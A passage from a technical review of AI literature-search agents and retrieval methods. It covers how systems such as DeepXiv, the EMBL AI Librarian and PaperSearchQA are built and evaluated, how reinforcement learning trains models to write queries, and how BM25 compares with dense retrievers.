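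This is roughly how a busy researcher reads, but it makes the agent dependent on the summaries, which were written by a small model with 4 billion parameters. If the model left an important caveat out of a section's summary, the agent might never open that section. DeepXiv's search covers titles, abstracts and section summaries but not full texts, so it could miss the kind of detail deep in a paper that LitQA2 asks about.

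Qian and colleagues tested DeepXiv's search on 50 requests, each with one correct paper. DeepXiv found that paper more often than five other services, including Google Scholar and Ai2's Asta, and did so quickly. However, the sample requests read like paraphrases of abstracts, which suits an index made of abstracts and summaries. On 47 harder questions, agents using DeepXiv gave better answers and read less text than agents using Google Search and a tool for reading full pages.

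The EMBL AI Librarian returns only the relevant sentences from papers. An agent sends a question in ordinary language, and a model turns it into up to seven queries for Europe PMC, a free database of life-science papers. For the yeast question, one query might search the chemical field for caffeine and the organism field for *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, while another searches abstracts for "chronological lifespan". Software discards queries with syntax errors. Each remaining query can return up to 50 papers, for a maximum of 350.

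The Librarian next ranks the paragraphs of each open-access paper with BM25. It keeps up to 16, always including the abstract, and numbers their sentences. A model reads the sentences and returns the numbers of the useful ones in order of relevance. Because the model returns numbers instead of rewriting the text, the calling agent receives the paper's exact words. Each piece of evidence also comes with its source and the query that found it.

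With the Librarian, GLM-5's citation F1 rose from 67.0 to 73.8 on biomedicine and from 68.5 to 79.4 on neuroscience. Some of that gain may come from Europe PMC's different and more recent collection. In another test, an agent running on GPT-5.4 scored about 8 points higher with the Librarian than with web search on LitQA2 questions asked without multiple-choice options.

Google DeepMind has packaged literature work as "skills", sets of instructions and tools that an agent can load for a particular job. *Gemini for Science* (Kohli and Matias, 2026) introduced science skills for Google's agent platform, Antigravity. On December 1, *Google Antigravity* (Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues, 2026) announced two more, Dataset Curator and Citation Checker.

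Dataset Curator extracts measurements from tables in papers and supplementary spreadsheets, and links each number to its source. *Google Antigravity Adds Citation Checks and Data Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports DeepMind's estimate that the tool can reduce weeks of work to hours. Citation Checker tests whether a cited paper supports the claim made about it. Google also upgraded its Paper Finder skill, which is separate from Ai2's agent of the same name.

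### What the calling system still has to do

An AI Scientist could call any of these systems, and replacing one search module with another can be fairly easy. *EMBL AI Librarian* describes such a replacement in ProClaim, an agent that decides whether the literature supports a biological claim. On 419 claims about molecular interactions, ProClaim's verdicts matched those of experts 75% of the time with its original search of PubMed and Semantic Scholar, and 80% of the time with the Librarian.

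A much simpler agent, which used one prompt to turn the evidence into a verdict, also improved with the same change, from 51% to 66%. But when both agents used the Librarian and the same language model, ProClaim still scored 14 points higher. ProClaim labels each piece of evidence separately and searches again if it has too little, so how the caller handles the evidence matters a lot even when the search module is good.

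The caller also has to judge the quality of the studies, because these systems offer little beyond the citation counts that several AI Scientists already use. PaperQA2 attaches the journal and citation count to its evidence, and OpenScholar uses citation counts in its ranking. DeepXiv can report a paper's citations, journal and views on the social network X. The Librarian selects sentences only for relevance. ProClaim's original version used journal impact factors and citation counts to decide when it had enough evidence. A later version dropped them because the Librarian does not provide them, and agreement with the experts still rose. The search changed at the same time, but the result gives little reason to think that those numbers helped much.

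Theorizer shows how a caller can add its own standard of evidence. When Jansen and colleagues tested its theories against later papers, they had a model specify what comparison a paper must report before it could count for or against a prediction. If the prediction was that a method improves translation, the paper had to report results with and without that method. They then calculated

$$P_{\text{pred}} = \frac{C_{\text{supp}}}{C_{\text{supp}} + C_{\text{cont}}}$$

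where $C_{\text{supp}}$ is the number of papers that support the prediction and $C_{\text{cont}}$ the number that contradict it. The rule about comparisons excludes papers that are merely on topic, which is a real form of appraisal. But every paper that passes counts equally, so three small supporting studies and one large contradictory study would give a score of 0.75.

For a novelty check, the caller also needs to know the search's recall, the share of relevant papers it finds. Skarlinski and colleagues gave ContraCrow 42 statements that, as far as they knew, nobody had studied, and it correctly reported a lack of evidence for 98% of them. A test like this can't measure recall, because a search engine that never found anything would score 100%.

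## Training experiments that teach a model to search

PaperQA2 and Paper Finder use prompts and fixed code to control how they search, and leave the language model as its developer released it. Another approach is to train the model by letting it practise searching. Burgess and colleagues did this with biomedical abstracts in *PaperSearchQA*. They took their training method from *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which used general-knowledge questions and Wikipedia.

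### How the training works

Both projects apply RLVR to a model that can reason, search and read before it answers. In Search-R1, the model can take up to four actions per question, each a search or a final answer. A program then gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise.

One question was where the singer behind Curious, a women's perfume, was born. The trained model searched for the perfume, found that the singer was Britney Spears, and searched for her birthplace. A passage gave McComb, Mississippi. The model ran one more search to check the location and then answered correctly. A model with similar training but no search tool wrongly identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston.

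Nobody marks the queries themselves, so the model has to work out which ones help from the final mark alone. *PaperSearchQA* uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts. If attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ earns reward $r_i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

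If two of five attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each success has an advantage of about 1.2 and each failure about −0.8. The algorithm then makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts a little more likely, and everything it wrote in the failures a little less likely. A useless query therefore becomes more likely if the attempt succeeded by luck, and a good query becomes less likely if the attempt went wrong later. If all five attempts succeed or all five fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

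Over the whole training set, the aim is to find the model that maximises

$$J(\theta) = \operatorname{mean}_{x,\,y}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D(\pi_\theta,\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a training question, and $y$ is the full text of an attempt to answer it, including the passages the search engine returned. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the 1 or 0, and the formula averages it over all questions and attempts.

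The second half of the formula penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior, which discourages it from producing strange text that happens to earn rewards. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

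An attempt contains both text the model generated and passages the search engine returned. Updating the model on all of it would also train the model to produce the retrieved passages. Jin and colleagues therefore mask those passages, meaning that their tokens don't count towards the update. The passages remain in the model's input, so it can still use them in its next step. Without the mask, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model across seven tests fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

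That 43.1% compares with 30.4% for plain retrieval, in which the software searches once, using the question as the query, and gives the results to an untrained model. But training also helps with things other than searching. When Jin and colleagues trained a model of the same size with no search tool, it averaged 27.1%, up from 18.1% for the untrained model answering directly.

### The PaperSearchQA experiment

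To train in the same way on science, Burgess and colleagues needed thousands of technical questions that a program could grade. The existing source, an annual biomedical challenge called BioASQ, uses human-written questions and is too small. So they had GPT-4.1 write three questions for each abstract in a random sample, guided by ten categories such as disease-linked mutations, treatments and laboratory methods. Biomedical scientists reviewed batches of 200 questions while the team refined the prompts.

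GPT-4.1 also listed synonyms for each answer, so that "apolipoprotein C-III" would count as correct for APOC3. It then reworded half of the questions, because the first versions often copied phrases from the abstract, which made the search too easy. The process produced 54,907 training questions and 5,000 test questions and cost about $600 in model fees. The agents search a collection of 16 million PubMed abstracts, including those used to write the questions.

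Burgess and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024, using BM25 as the search engine. Training took about 30 hours on eight graphics processors, and in some runs the reward collapsed to zero. They tested the agents on their own 5,000 questions and on 1,609 short-answer questions from BioASQ. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the answer key or a listed synonym.

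| Method | 3B, own test | 3B, BioASQ | 7B, own test | 7B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, direct answer | 16.7 | 15.8 | 27.5 | 24.9 |
| Closed-book, step-by-step reasoning | 20.3 | 16.5 | 29.7 | 23.4 |
| Plain retrieval | 32.0 | 30.0 | 36.5 | 29.7 |
| Search-o1 (an untrained model, prompted to search as it reasons) | 30.8 | 29.4 | 36.5 | 31.5 |
| PaperQA2 with the same model and abstracts | 32.4 | 33.1 | 37.1 | 32.8 |
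| Search agent trained with RLVR | 41.6 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 44.8 |

The larger trained agent beat plain retrieval by 14.5 points on the *PaperSearchQA* test and by 15.1 on BioASQ, though the paper's text gives the BioASQ gap as 9.3, which does not match its table. With this many questions, chance in which ones were included could explain only a small part of either gap. The BioASQ result is more persuasive because people wrote those questions and the agent had not trained on BioASQ, so it is unlikely that the agent had only learned GPT-4.1's habits as a question writer.

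The comparison with PaperQA2 is less informative because PaperQA2's score mostly reflects running a system built for a capable model on a tiny one. To make the comparison fair, Burgess and colleagues gave PaperQA2 the same small model and the same abstracts. But PaperQA2 was designed to read full papers, and its summaries had already proved harmful when weaker models wrote them.

A more serious gap is that *PaperSearchQA* does not include a model trained without search, as Jin and colleagues did. The marking program ignores capital letters and articles such as "the" but otherwise requires an exact match, so a model can gain marks just by learning to answer "hypothalamus" instead of a longer phrase. The untrained models received the same formatting instructions, but only the trained ones had thousands of chances to learn which answers the program accepts. Some of the 14.5 points may therefore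 come from learning the answer format rather than from searching better.

The experiment also did not include a model trained to imitate good searches. It shows that reinforcement learning beats several kinds of prompting with the same small model, but it does not show that reinforcement learning is "essential".

### What the agents learned to do

The most useful result on query writing is that the trained agent answered 57.2% of the original questions correctly but only 44.9% of the reworded ones. The agent seems to have often failed to translate the questioner's vocabulary into the abstract's, which is a large part of writing a query. Some of the reworded questions may also be less clear. Burgess and colleagues don't report the same split for the untrained models, so we don't know whether training made the agent better at translating between the two vocabularies.

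When Burgess and colleagues replaced BM25 with a dense retriever called E5, accuracy changed by no more than two points in any experiment, even though dense retrieval should help with this problem because it matches meanings instead of words. They suggest that even a reworded question has to keep some technical terms, which are enough for a keyword search, or that E5 works poorly on scientific language.

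In the transcripts, the agent usually extracted keywords from the question and joined them into a query. Asked which alga causes mastitis in cattle, it listed the key parts of the question, searched for "algae causing mastitis in cattle" and answered *Prototheca*. This strategy became much more common as training went on, and the agent's behaviour became less varied. Burgess and colleagues suspect that the questions were too alike to reward anything else. The strategy suits short factual questions and needs little specialist knowledge. But a system looking for evidence against its own hypothesis would have to search for the effect as somebody in another field might have described it.

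A breakdown by category suggests that letting the agent write its own queries can lower scores. On questions about genetic mutations, the smaller agent scored 27%, compared with 40% for plain retrieval. However, the agent's category scores average about 38%, while the main results give its overall score as 41.6%, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

After reading the retrieved abstracts, the agents tended to answer immediately, with very little written reasoning. Burgess and colleagues think this may be because the questions were easy to answer with the right abstract in view, or because training had improved the model's reading in ways that don't appear in its written reasoning. Comparing studies would not have improved the agents' scores, because each answer came from a single abstract, which was assumed to be correct.

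This kind of reward could penalise good appraisal of evidence. One of the paper's example questions asks for the most effective drug for nerve damage caused by oxaliplatin, a chemotherapy drug, and the expected answer is duloxetine. If a larger trial favoured another drug, an agent that found that trial and weighed the evidence properly would score 0 for naming that drug. The team's experts judged that questions with more than one defensible answer were rare in the dataset, but such questions would be common in an AI Scientist's work.

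Burgess and colleagues warn that agents without some check on quality may amplify outdated, retracted or flawed studies. They suggest that later systems score how well a paper's figures and data support its conclusions, but they did not build or test such a score.

### Do larger models know more or search better?

Burgess and colleagues infer that the 7B agent scored higher because of its stored knowledge. Averaged across both tests, searching after training added 20.2 points to the smaller model's closed-book score and 21.4 to the larger one's. They reason that the larger model should have gained noticeably more if it were also better at writing queries or understanding the results.

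The trained agent's lead over plain retrieval, however, grew with model size, from 9.6 to 14.5 points on the *PaperSearchQA* test and from 5.5 to 15.1 on BioASQ. Plain retrieval searches once, using the question as its query, so this lead reflects the trained agent's own queries, its use of the results and its style of answering. The total gain over closed-book answering stayed level only because plain retrieval helped the larger model less, adding 6.8 points on *PaperSearchQA* compared with 11.7 for the smaller one.

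The larger model also had less room to improve, since it already knew many of the easier answers. On the *PaperSearchQA* test, trained searching closed about 27% of the gap to a perfect score for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. Jin and colleagues saw a similar pattern on general questions, where their best 3B agent beat plain retrieval by 6.6 points and their best 7B agent beat it by 12.7. They concluded that larger models are better at learning how to search.

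Accuracy alone cannot settle the matter, but the dataset would allow better tests. It records which abstract each question came from, so researchers could count how often each agent's queries return that abstract. They could also give the smaller model the documents that the larger one found and see how much its score rises. Burgess and colleagues report neither test, so their inference seems weak.

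### Rewarding the papers found

Training can also reward a model for the papers its search returns, whether or not they are used to answer a question. *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3B model to write queries this way. In the main literature-search test, the model receives the subject of a medical systematic review, described by its patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. It reasons briefly and writes one query with AND and OR operators, which the software sends to the live PubMed search engine. The answer key is the set of studies the published review cited.

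The reward depends on how many of those studies appear in the first 3,000 results. A query earns 5 points if it finds at least 70% of them, 3 points for at least 40% and half a point for at least 10%. If it finds fewer than 5%, it loses 3.5 points. The model also earns a reward for writing in the correct format. Because it gets some credit for partial success, the model can start improving long before it writes a very good query.

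Training raised the model's recall on 4,217 test reviews from less than 10% to 65.1%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, each reached about 20%. LEADS, an earlier 7B model that was trained to imitate reference queries, reached 24.7%. On a registry of clinical trials, recall was 63.2% for the new model and 32.1% for LEADS.

These results are much stronger evidence than *PaperSearchQA* that training can improve queries, because recall measures the search directly. They also fit the stronger reading of Burgess and colleagues' prediction, in which somebody has to add the specialist skill. But the comparison covers general models from 2024, and current ones may have already learned much of this skill.

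Jiang and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning is better than imitation for this task. The evidence for that is weaker because LEADS had poor examples to imitate. Its training queries came partly from GPT-4o, which was bad at the task.

In one test case, the question was whether desmopressin reduces the need for blood transfusions around the time of surgery, and the review cited 27 studies. GPT-4o joined "perioperative", "desmopressin" and "blood transfusion" with AND, and found 4 of those studies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added "surgery" as an alternative to "perioperative" and DDAVP as another name for the drug, and found 20. The trained model also used DDAVP and restricted the search to randomised controlled trials.

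That last restriction selects papers by study design. The model probably learned it because medical reviews often cite randomised trials, so the habit might not carry over to a field with few trials. Selecting randomised trials is also not the same as appraising them, since a randomised trial can be badly run. The rest of the query looks odd because, taken literally, it requires the term "DDAVP" but makes "desmopressin", another name for the same drug, optional. Jiang and colleagues say that training can find patterns that suit the search engine but would not occur to experts.

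The reward does not depend on precision within the first 3,000 results. A query that returned 3,000 papers, including 20 of the 27 studies, would score well despite a precision of 0.7%. A research system could use such a query only if something else then sorted the results.

Reasoning before writing the query also improved recall. Without it, recall reached only 51.9% and the model's queries became very long; one repeated "ovarian atrophy" many times. When the model reasoned first, this reasoning got shorter as training went on, apparently because it was needed mainly early on, to explore different kinds of query.

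In separate tests on general questions, Jiang and colleagues found that models often put a remembered answer into the query. Their trained model did this in at least 40% of its queries on one trivia dataset, and removing the remembered answers made the results much worse. This is further reason to doubt that the ability to write good queries is sharply separate from stored knowledge. The habit is also risky for research, because a query that contains the expected answer will tend to return papers that mention it. This is efficient when the remembered answer is right, but an agent testing a hypothesis also needs to find papers that contradict it.

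### Rewarding each step of a search

The DeepRetrieval model writes one query and stops, while a researcher might read the results, search again or follow up the references. *PaperScout* (Pan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier agent, PaSa, that learned when to search, when to follow references and when to stop, but always worked through its papers in the order they were queued. The paper's own agent, also called PaperScout, has no queue. At each step it sees up to 20 of the most relevant papers found so far, half of which it has already checked for references. It can then send new queries, collect the references of chosen papers, or do both.

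PaperScout earns a reward after every step instead of waiting for the end. With slightly simplified notation, the reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{top-}k(\mathcal{V}_t)} \rho(p) \;-\; \eta\, n_t$$

where $\mathcal{V}_t$ is the set of new papers found at that step, $\rho(p)$ is a second model's estimate of the probability that paper $p$ is relevant, and $n_t$ counts actions that repeat earlier ones. Pan and colleagues count only the best three papers ($k=3$) and set the penalty $\eta$ to 0.5. Suppose a step finds four new papers with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 but also repeats an old query. Its reward is $0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 - 0.5 = 1.6$.

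This reward needs no list of correct papers, so it could work for topics that nobody has reviewed. But the agent learns to find whatever papers the second model rates as relevant based on their titles and abstracts. If that model misses an important paper because its abstract uses unfamiliar language, the agent will learn to miss it too. Like the other rewards, this one does not measure whether a study is sound.

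Before training, the 4B model took few actions and soon stopped finding anything new. Qwen3-Max, a much larger model without this training, mostly followed references and rarely tried a new query. After training, the 4B model balanced following references with trying new queries, and its recall on 50 real requests from researchers rose from 49.7% to 57.4%.

Pan and colleagues also tried giving all the step rewards at the end of the search. A given search still earned the same total, but the agent's rewards levelled off at a lower value during training. This suggests that immediate feedback helps, although they show the difference only in the training rewards, not in the number of correct papers found.

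Experiments with question answering have been less encouraging. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) extended the Search-R1 method with a bonus of 0.1 when an agent gave a wrong answer but had retrieved a passage containing the right one. Average accuracy fell in three of four comparisons, at most from 38.9% to 34.0%, and rose by 0.3 points in the other. Larger bonuses gave worse results. Jin and colleagues conclude that rewarding the final answer is already enough to teach the model to write good queries.

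That conclusion is a little too strong, because their bonus was crude. It checked only whether the answer's exact words appeared somewhere in the results, and it applied only after a failure. A different reward, for using the search markers correctly, helped much more in some cases. It raised one 3B model from 30.3% to 38.9%, mainly because that model had no previous training in following instructions.

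They also found that the search engine affects what an agent learns. An agent that received random passages during training stopped searching altogether. Agents that used BM25 over Wikipedia searched often but inefficiently, while those that used a good dense retriever trained more steadily.

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained agents on the same 9,000 general-knowledge questions, using either the plain answer reward or one of three methods that give credit to individual steps. They did this in five settings, each a different combination of model and format for calling the search tool. The plain reward had the best average accuracy in three settings, and two of the step methods each did best in one of the other two.

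The third step method scores a search by how much the model's estimated probability of the correct answer rises after it reads the results. This method nearly matched the plain reward with one of the stronger models (49.1% against 49.5%) but did much worse with a weaker model (29.7% against 45.5%), probably because the weaker model's estimates were too unreliable to guide its training.

Missing documents mattered more than the choice of reward. Zhao and colleagues found that 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions depended on articles absent from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many such experiments use. Agents sometimes answered these questions correctly anyway, presumably from memory or by luck, so training rewarded them as if their searches had worked. Adding the missing articles raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between training methods. *PaperSearchQA* largely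 avoids this problem because every question comes from an abstract in the collection that its agents search.

The findings of Pan and colleagues and these later results may both be right, because the tasks differ. A step reward can measure progress in collecting papers, since each new relevant paper counts towards the goal. It is less reliable for question answering, where a search can return useful-looking passages that don't help, or an agent can answer correctly without finding such passages.

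Zhao and colleagues also measured recall, the share of the documents needed for an answer that the agents found. An agent trained with the plain answer reward found 37.2% of them, compared with 41.7% for its untrained counterpart. Two of the three step methods also lowered recall, one only slightly, while the third raised it from 40.0% to 49.6%. Rewarding right answers can therefore reduce the share of the evidence an agent finds. *PaperSearchQA* reports only answer accuracy, so its results can't rule out the same effect.

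## Controlled comparisons of query wording and search engines

Jiang and colleagues trained a model that wrote queries that look odd to a person but suit PubMed's search engine. Writing a good query may therefore depend on knowing the engine as well as the subject. Several research teams have tried to separate the two by changing either the wording of the queries or the engine while keeping most of the search system fixed.

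### Why wording matters to a keyword search

Nearly all of these comparisons include BM25. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive it from a theory of how likely a document is to be relevant. For a query $q$, a document $d$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(d,q)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1(1-b+b\,\ell)}$$

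The sum runs over the words in the query. $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word $t$, so the logarithm gives rare words more weight. The word appears $f_t$ times in $d$, and $\ell$ is the length of $d$ divided by the average length. The constant $k_1$ controls how much extra credit a document gets for repeating a word, and $b$ controls how strongly the formula marks down long documents. With the common settings $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$, three uses of a word in a document of average length count 1.57 times as much as one use, and more repeats never raise this above 2.2.

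Suppose a collection holds a million abstracts, and someone asks, "Does long-term use of metformin lower the risk of dementia in older patients with diabetes?" Paper A studies this question, but its abstract uses "adults over 65" and "hazard ratio" instead of "older patients" and "risk." Paper B reports that long-term use of statins (cholesterol drugs) is associated with a lower risk of heart attack in older patients with diabetes. Both abstracts are of average length and use each matching word once, so each match adds that word's weight to the abstract's score.

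| Query word | Abstracts containing it | Weight | In paper A | In paper B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| metformin | 1,000 | 6.9 | yes | no |
| dementia | 10,000 | 4.6 | yes | no |
| diabetes | 30,000 | 3.5 | yes | yes |
| long-term | 50,000 | 3.0 | no | yes |
| older | 50,000 | 3.0 | no | yes |
| lower | 100,000 | 2.3 | no | yes |
| risk | 100,000 | 2.3 | no | yes |
| use | 300,000 | 1.2 | no | yes |
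| patients | 300,000 | 1.2 | no | yes |

If the searcher sends the whole question, paper B scores 16.5 and paper A scores 15.0. Paper B ranks first despite being about the wrong drug and the wrong disease, because it contains seven fairly common words from the question, and their combined score is higher than that of the three words in paper A. If the searcher sends only "metformin dementia", paper A scores 11.5 and paper B scores 0.

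The short query can still miss relevant papers that use a different term. A paper on metformin and Alzheimer's disease that never uses the word "dementia" would score 6.9, the same as any other abstract of that length that mentions metformin once. To find it reliably, the searcher has to know that Alzheimer's is a form of dementia and send a second query. A dense retriever may connect the two terms without that second query, and the extra words in the long question hurt its results less.

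### One agent with three search engines

*SAGE*, published in February 2026, tests how agents and search engines work together. It has 1,200 questions from computer science, natural science, healthcare and the humanities, and a collection of about 200,000 papers. Half the questions are short-form, with one correct paper each. A typical short-form question gives the paper's conference and number of references, describes a result from one of its figures, and names another paper that cites some of the same work. The other half are open-ended questions that describe a project and ask for background reading. For these, the score is the share of relevant papers the agent finds, with the two most relevant counting double.

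The researchers tested one agent, DR Tulu from Ai2, and varied only its search engine and the number of papers each search returned. They compared BM25 with two dense retrievers built on language models, the general-purpose gte-Qwen2 and ReasonIR, whose training focused on searches that need reasoning. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Search engine | Short-form, 5 results | Short-form, 10 results | Open-ended, 5 results | Open-ended, 10 results |
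|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 75.8 | 81.2 | 25.5 | 30.7 |
| gte-Qwen2 | 46.9 | 63.0 | 26.0 | 33.0 |
| ReasonIR | 38.7 | 49.3 | 17.3 | 26.2 |

BM25, the oldest and simplest method, easily performed best on short-form questions. The researchers mainly attribute this to the way agents write queries, such as "RetinaQA ACL 2024 authors GrailQA s-expression citations". A string of rare terms is close to ideal for BM25, but the dense retrievers were trained on questions in ordinary language.

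This can't be the whole explanation, because SearchR1-32B, an agent that writes its queries as natural sentences, still did better with BM25. With five results per search, it scored 35.0% with BM25, 17.5% with gte-Qwen2 and 12.9% with ReasonIR. The length of the papers probably matters as well, because the dense retrievers had to fit up to 32,000 tokens of each paper into a single vector, which leaves little room for a detail in one figure. The short-form questions also contain titles and technical names, which are easier to find by exact matching.

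BM25's advantage disappeared on the open-ended questions, where gte-Qwen2 did slightly better. These questions describe a research area and have ten or more acceptable papers on average, so matching one exact term matters less. The researchers also found that DR Tulu's queries for these questions were too similar, so it may have missed much of the relevant work whichever engine it used.

In another experiment, they added bibliographic details and eight keywords, chosen by a language model, to the start of every paper. BM25's short-form score rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, while the dense retrievers gained less than two points. But the short-form questions ask about some of these details, such as venue and year, so the method might help less with an ordinary request.

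More searching did not reliably produce better answers. With web search on the short-form questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 15.6 searches and answered 38.0% correctly, while GPT-5 averaged 8.8 and answered 71.7% correctly. This suggests that an agent cannot make up for poorly aimed queries by searching more, though the comparison is between different models and does not show that extra searches are useless. On the open-ended questions, GPT-5 searched more than it had on the short-form ones, averaging 13.7 searches, and had the highest score of any agent using the web.

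### The engine's settings and the type of question

Earlier tests on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions about general web pages, had favoured dense retrieval over BM25. *SAGE* attributes this partly to shorter documents, which often have the answer near the start. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (Meng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) found that much of BM25's poor performance came from its settings. The original tests used $k_1=0.9$ and $b=0.4$, which suit short passages, but the documents average nearly 8,000 tokens.

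With those settings, an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-20b answered 25.9% of the questions correctly. With $k_1=10$ and $b=1$, which give more credit for repeated words and correct fully for document length, it answered 50.6% correctly. When Meng and colleagues cut the documents into passages of at most 250 words, the agent reached 57.2% with the original settings, a higher score than with any of four neural retrievers on the same passages.

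*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) reports a similar effect with a stronger model. On 100 of the questions, new BM25 settings raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82%. Both teams chose their settings using questions from the same benchmark, so the gains are probably slightly overstated. Still, they are as large as many of the differences between engines, so it is risky to conclude that an engine is poor from a test that used its default settings.

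The best search method also varies with the questions when single searches are compared without an agent. Researchers often score these searches with nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that BM25 scored 0.652 on SciFact, a test of finding evidence for scientific claims, and that a dense retriever trained on scientific papers scored 0.479. On LitSearch, a set of literature requests about machine learning and language processing, a different dense retriever scored 0.485 and BM25 scored 0.378.

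*A Domain-Aware Pipeline for Structured Extraction and Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) finds the same split within one subject, superconductivity. BM25 put the right source in its top five for two-thirds of the questions about a named material's critical temperature, because the chemical formula is a distinctive term. It failed on all five of the more open-ended requests for evidence, while dense retrieval succeeded on two of them.

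Laboratory protocols are harder to find by keyword because a request may set several conditions at once. On *ProSearch* (2026), a benchmark of such requests, the keyword method BM25 averaged 0.145 across six scientific domains, compared with 0.255 for a retriever designed for searches that need reasoning. BM25 did better in one domain, so a research system that covers several fields would probably need more than one type of search.

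### Keywords or the whole question

*Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (Li and Zhao, September 2026) kept the search engine fixed and changed the instructions for writing queries. It used 540 questions from the benchmark AutoResearchBench, each describing one paper that the agent had to identify. The engine combined a BM25 search of 3.16 million titles and abstracts with one of 7,703 full texts.

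In one condition, Li and Zhao instructed the agent to use the full question, word for word, as every search query. In another, the agent wrote short, distinctive keyword queries and could change them between searches. The researchers recorded whether the target paper ever appeared in the search results and whether the agent then opened it, meaning that it searched the paper's text for evidence. They also tested a "read-first" rule, which required the agent to open a paper before searching again or answering.

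| Outcome | Whole question | Keywords | Keywords, read-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 96 | 133 | 133 |
| Wrong, target neither listed nor opened | 333 | 64 | 62 |
| Wrong, target listed but not opened | 67 | 277 | 273 |
| Wrong, target opened | 44 | 66 | 71 |
| No record because of a software error | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Keywords raised accuracy from 17.8% to 24.6%. The number of questions for which the target paper appeared in the results rose much more, from 207 to 476. On many of the questions the agent had failed because it never saw the paper, it now saw the paper in a list but passed over it.

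These two conditions differed in number of searches as well as wording. The keyword agent averaged 7.5 searches per question and the other agent 3.6, presumably because there is little point in sending the same question again. The comparison is therefore between a fixed question and keywords that the agent can revise. Most of the benefit seems to come from using keywords at all, since two more elaborate strategies scored close to plain keywords. Splitting the question into parts scored 25.6%, and rewriting queries after assessing the candidates scored 22.6%.

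One search could return up to 200 papers, and the agent missed some targets because they were far down the list. But even when the target first appeared in the top five, the agent opened it only 53% of the time. Limits on text or turns may also have contributed, since 167 of the 277 failures in which the target was listed but not opened ended at one of these limits.

The read-first rule was meant to fix this. If the agent tried to search again or answer without opening a paper, the software opened the highest-ranked unread paper from the latest results. The agent made 27% more searches within papers, but the number of questions on which it opened the target paper rose only from 191 to 199. The software forced 1,720 of these searches, and they reached the target on 22 questions. The extra reading helped little because the agent was mostly reading the wrong papers.

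Accuracy stayed at 24.6%, with 60 questions going from wrong to right and 60 from right to wrong. Li and Zhao ran each condition only once, so their results can't show how many of those 120 changes came from the rule. An agent often takes a different path when it repeats the same task, so two runs under identical rules might have differed almost as much.

The setting also made the target papers unusually easy to find. Half of the full texts in the collection were correct answers to questions in the wider benchmark, a concentration that a real search engine's index would not have. This may explain why the results differ from those of Ding, Shi and colleagues, whose agents lost most papers at the search stage, though their task was also vaguer.

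Li and Zhao requested "gpt-5.6-luna" in every condition but did not record which version the provider supplied or all of its reasoning settings. If the version changed between runs, that could explain part of the difference between conditions. It could more plausibly explain the 6.9-point gain in accuracy than the large change in how often the target appeared, which would be hard to attribute to the model.

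Hsu and colleagues found a similar gap between the documents listed and the documents read for general web questions. With GPT-5.5, BM25 returned 94.7% of the documents needed for an answer in its lists of up to 1,000. The agent saw excerpts from 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%. It still answered 83.1% of the questions correctly, since an excerpt is sometimes enough and an agent may not need every document.

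### Writing for a particular engine

Meng and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus to test having another program translate agents' keyword queries into questions, which may suit dense retrievers better. In one case, the agent searched for "61,880" together with "football attendance". A second copy of the same model, given only that query, rewrote it as "What is the football attendance number 61,880?", which doesn't ask for the match. When it also saw the agent's latest reasoning, it wrote "What football match had an attendance of 61,880?"

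Translation with the reasoning raised the agent's accuracy from 41.7% to 45.9% with the dense retriever Qwen3-Embed-8B, and from 51.6% to 55.7% with SPLADE-v3, a neural retriever that learns how much weight to give each word. With BM25, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 55.7%, and the share of needed documents found fell from 61.6% to 58.3%. Translation without the reasoning did not improve accuracy with either neural retriever, so the question had to express what the agent was trying to find as well as be grammatical.

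Even with translated queries, neither neural retriever beat BM25 with the agent's original queries. The simplest solution for an agent that writes keywords by default may be a good keyword search engine.

In *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write queries for particular search engines. The reward was based on how high the right document ranked. For BM25, the models learned to write short strings of keywords. For Contriever, a dense retriever trained on pairs of Wikipedia passages, they learned to write something like an encyclopaedia entry. When asked who wrote the song "God's Plan", one model searched with an invented paragraph about the song that named Drake as its writer.

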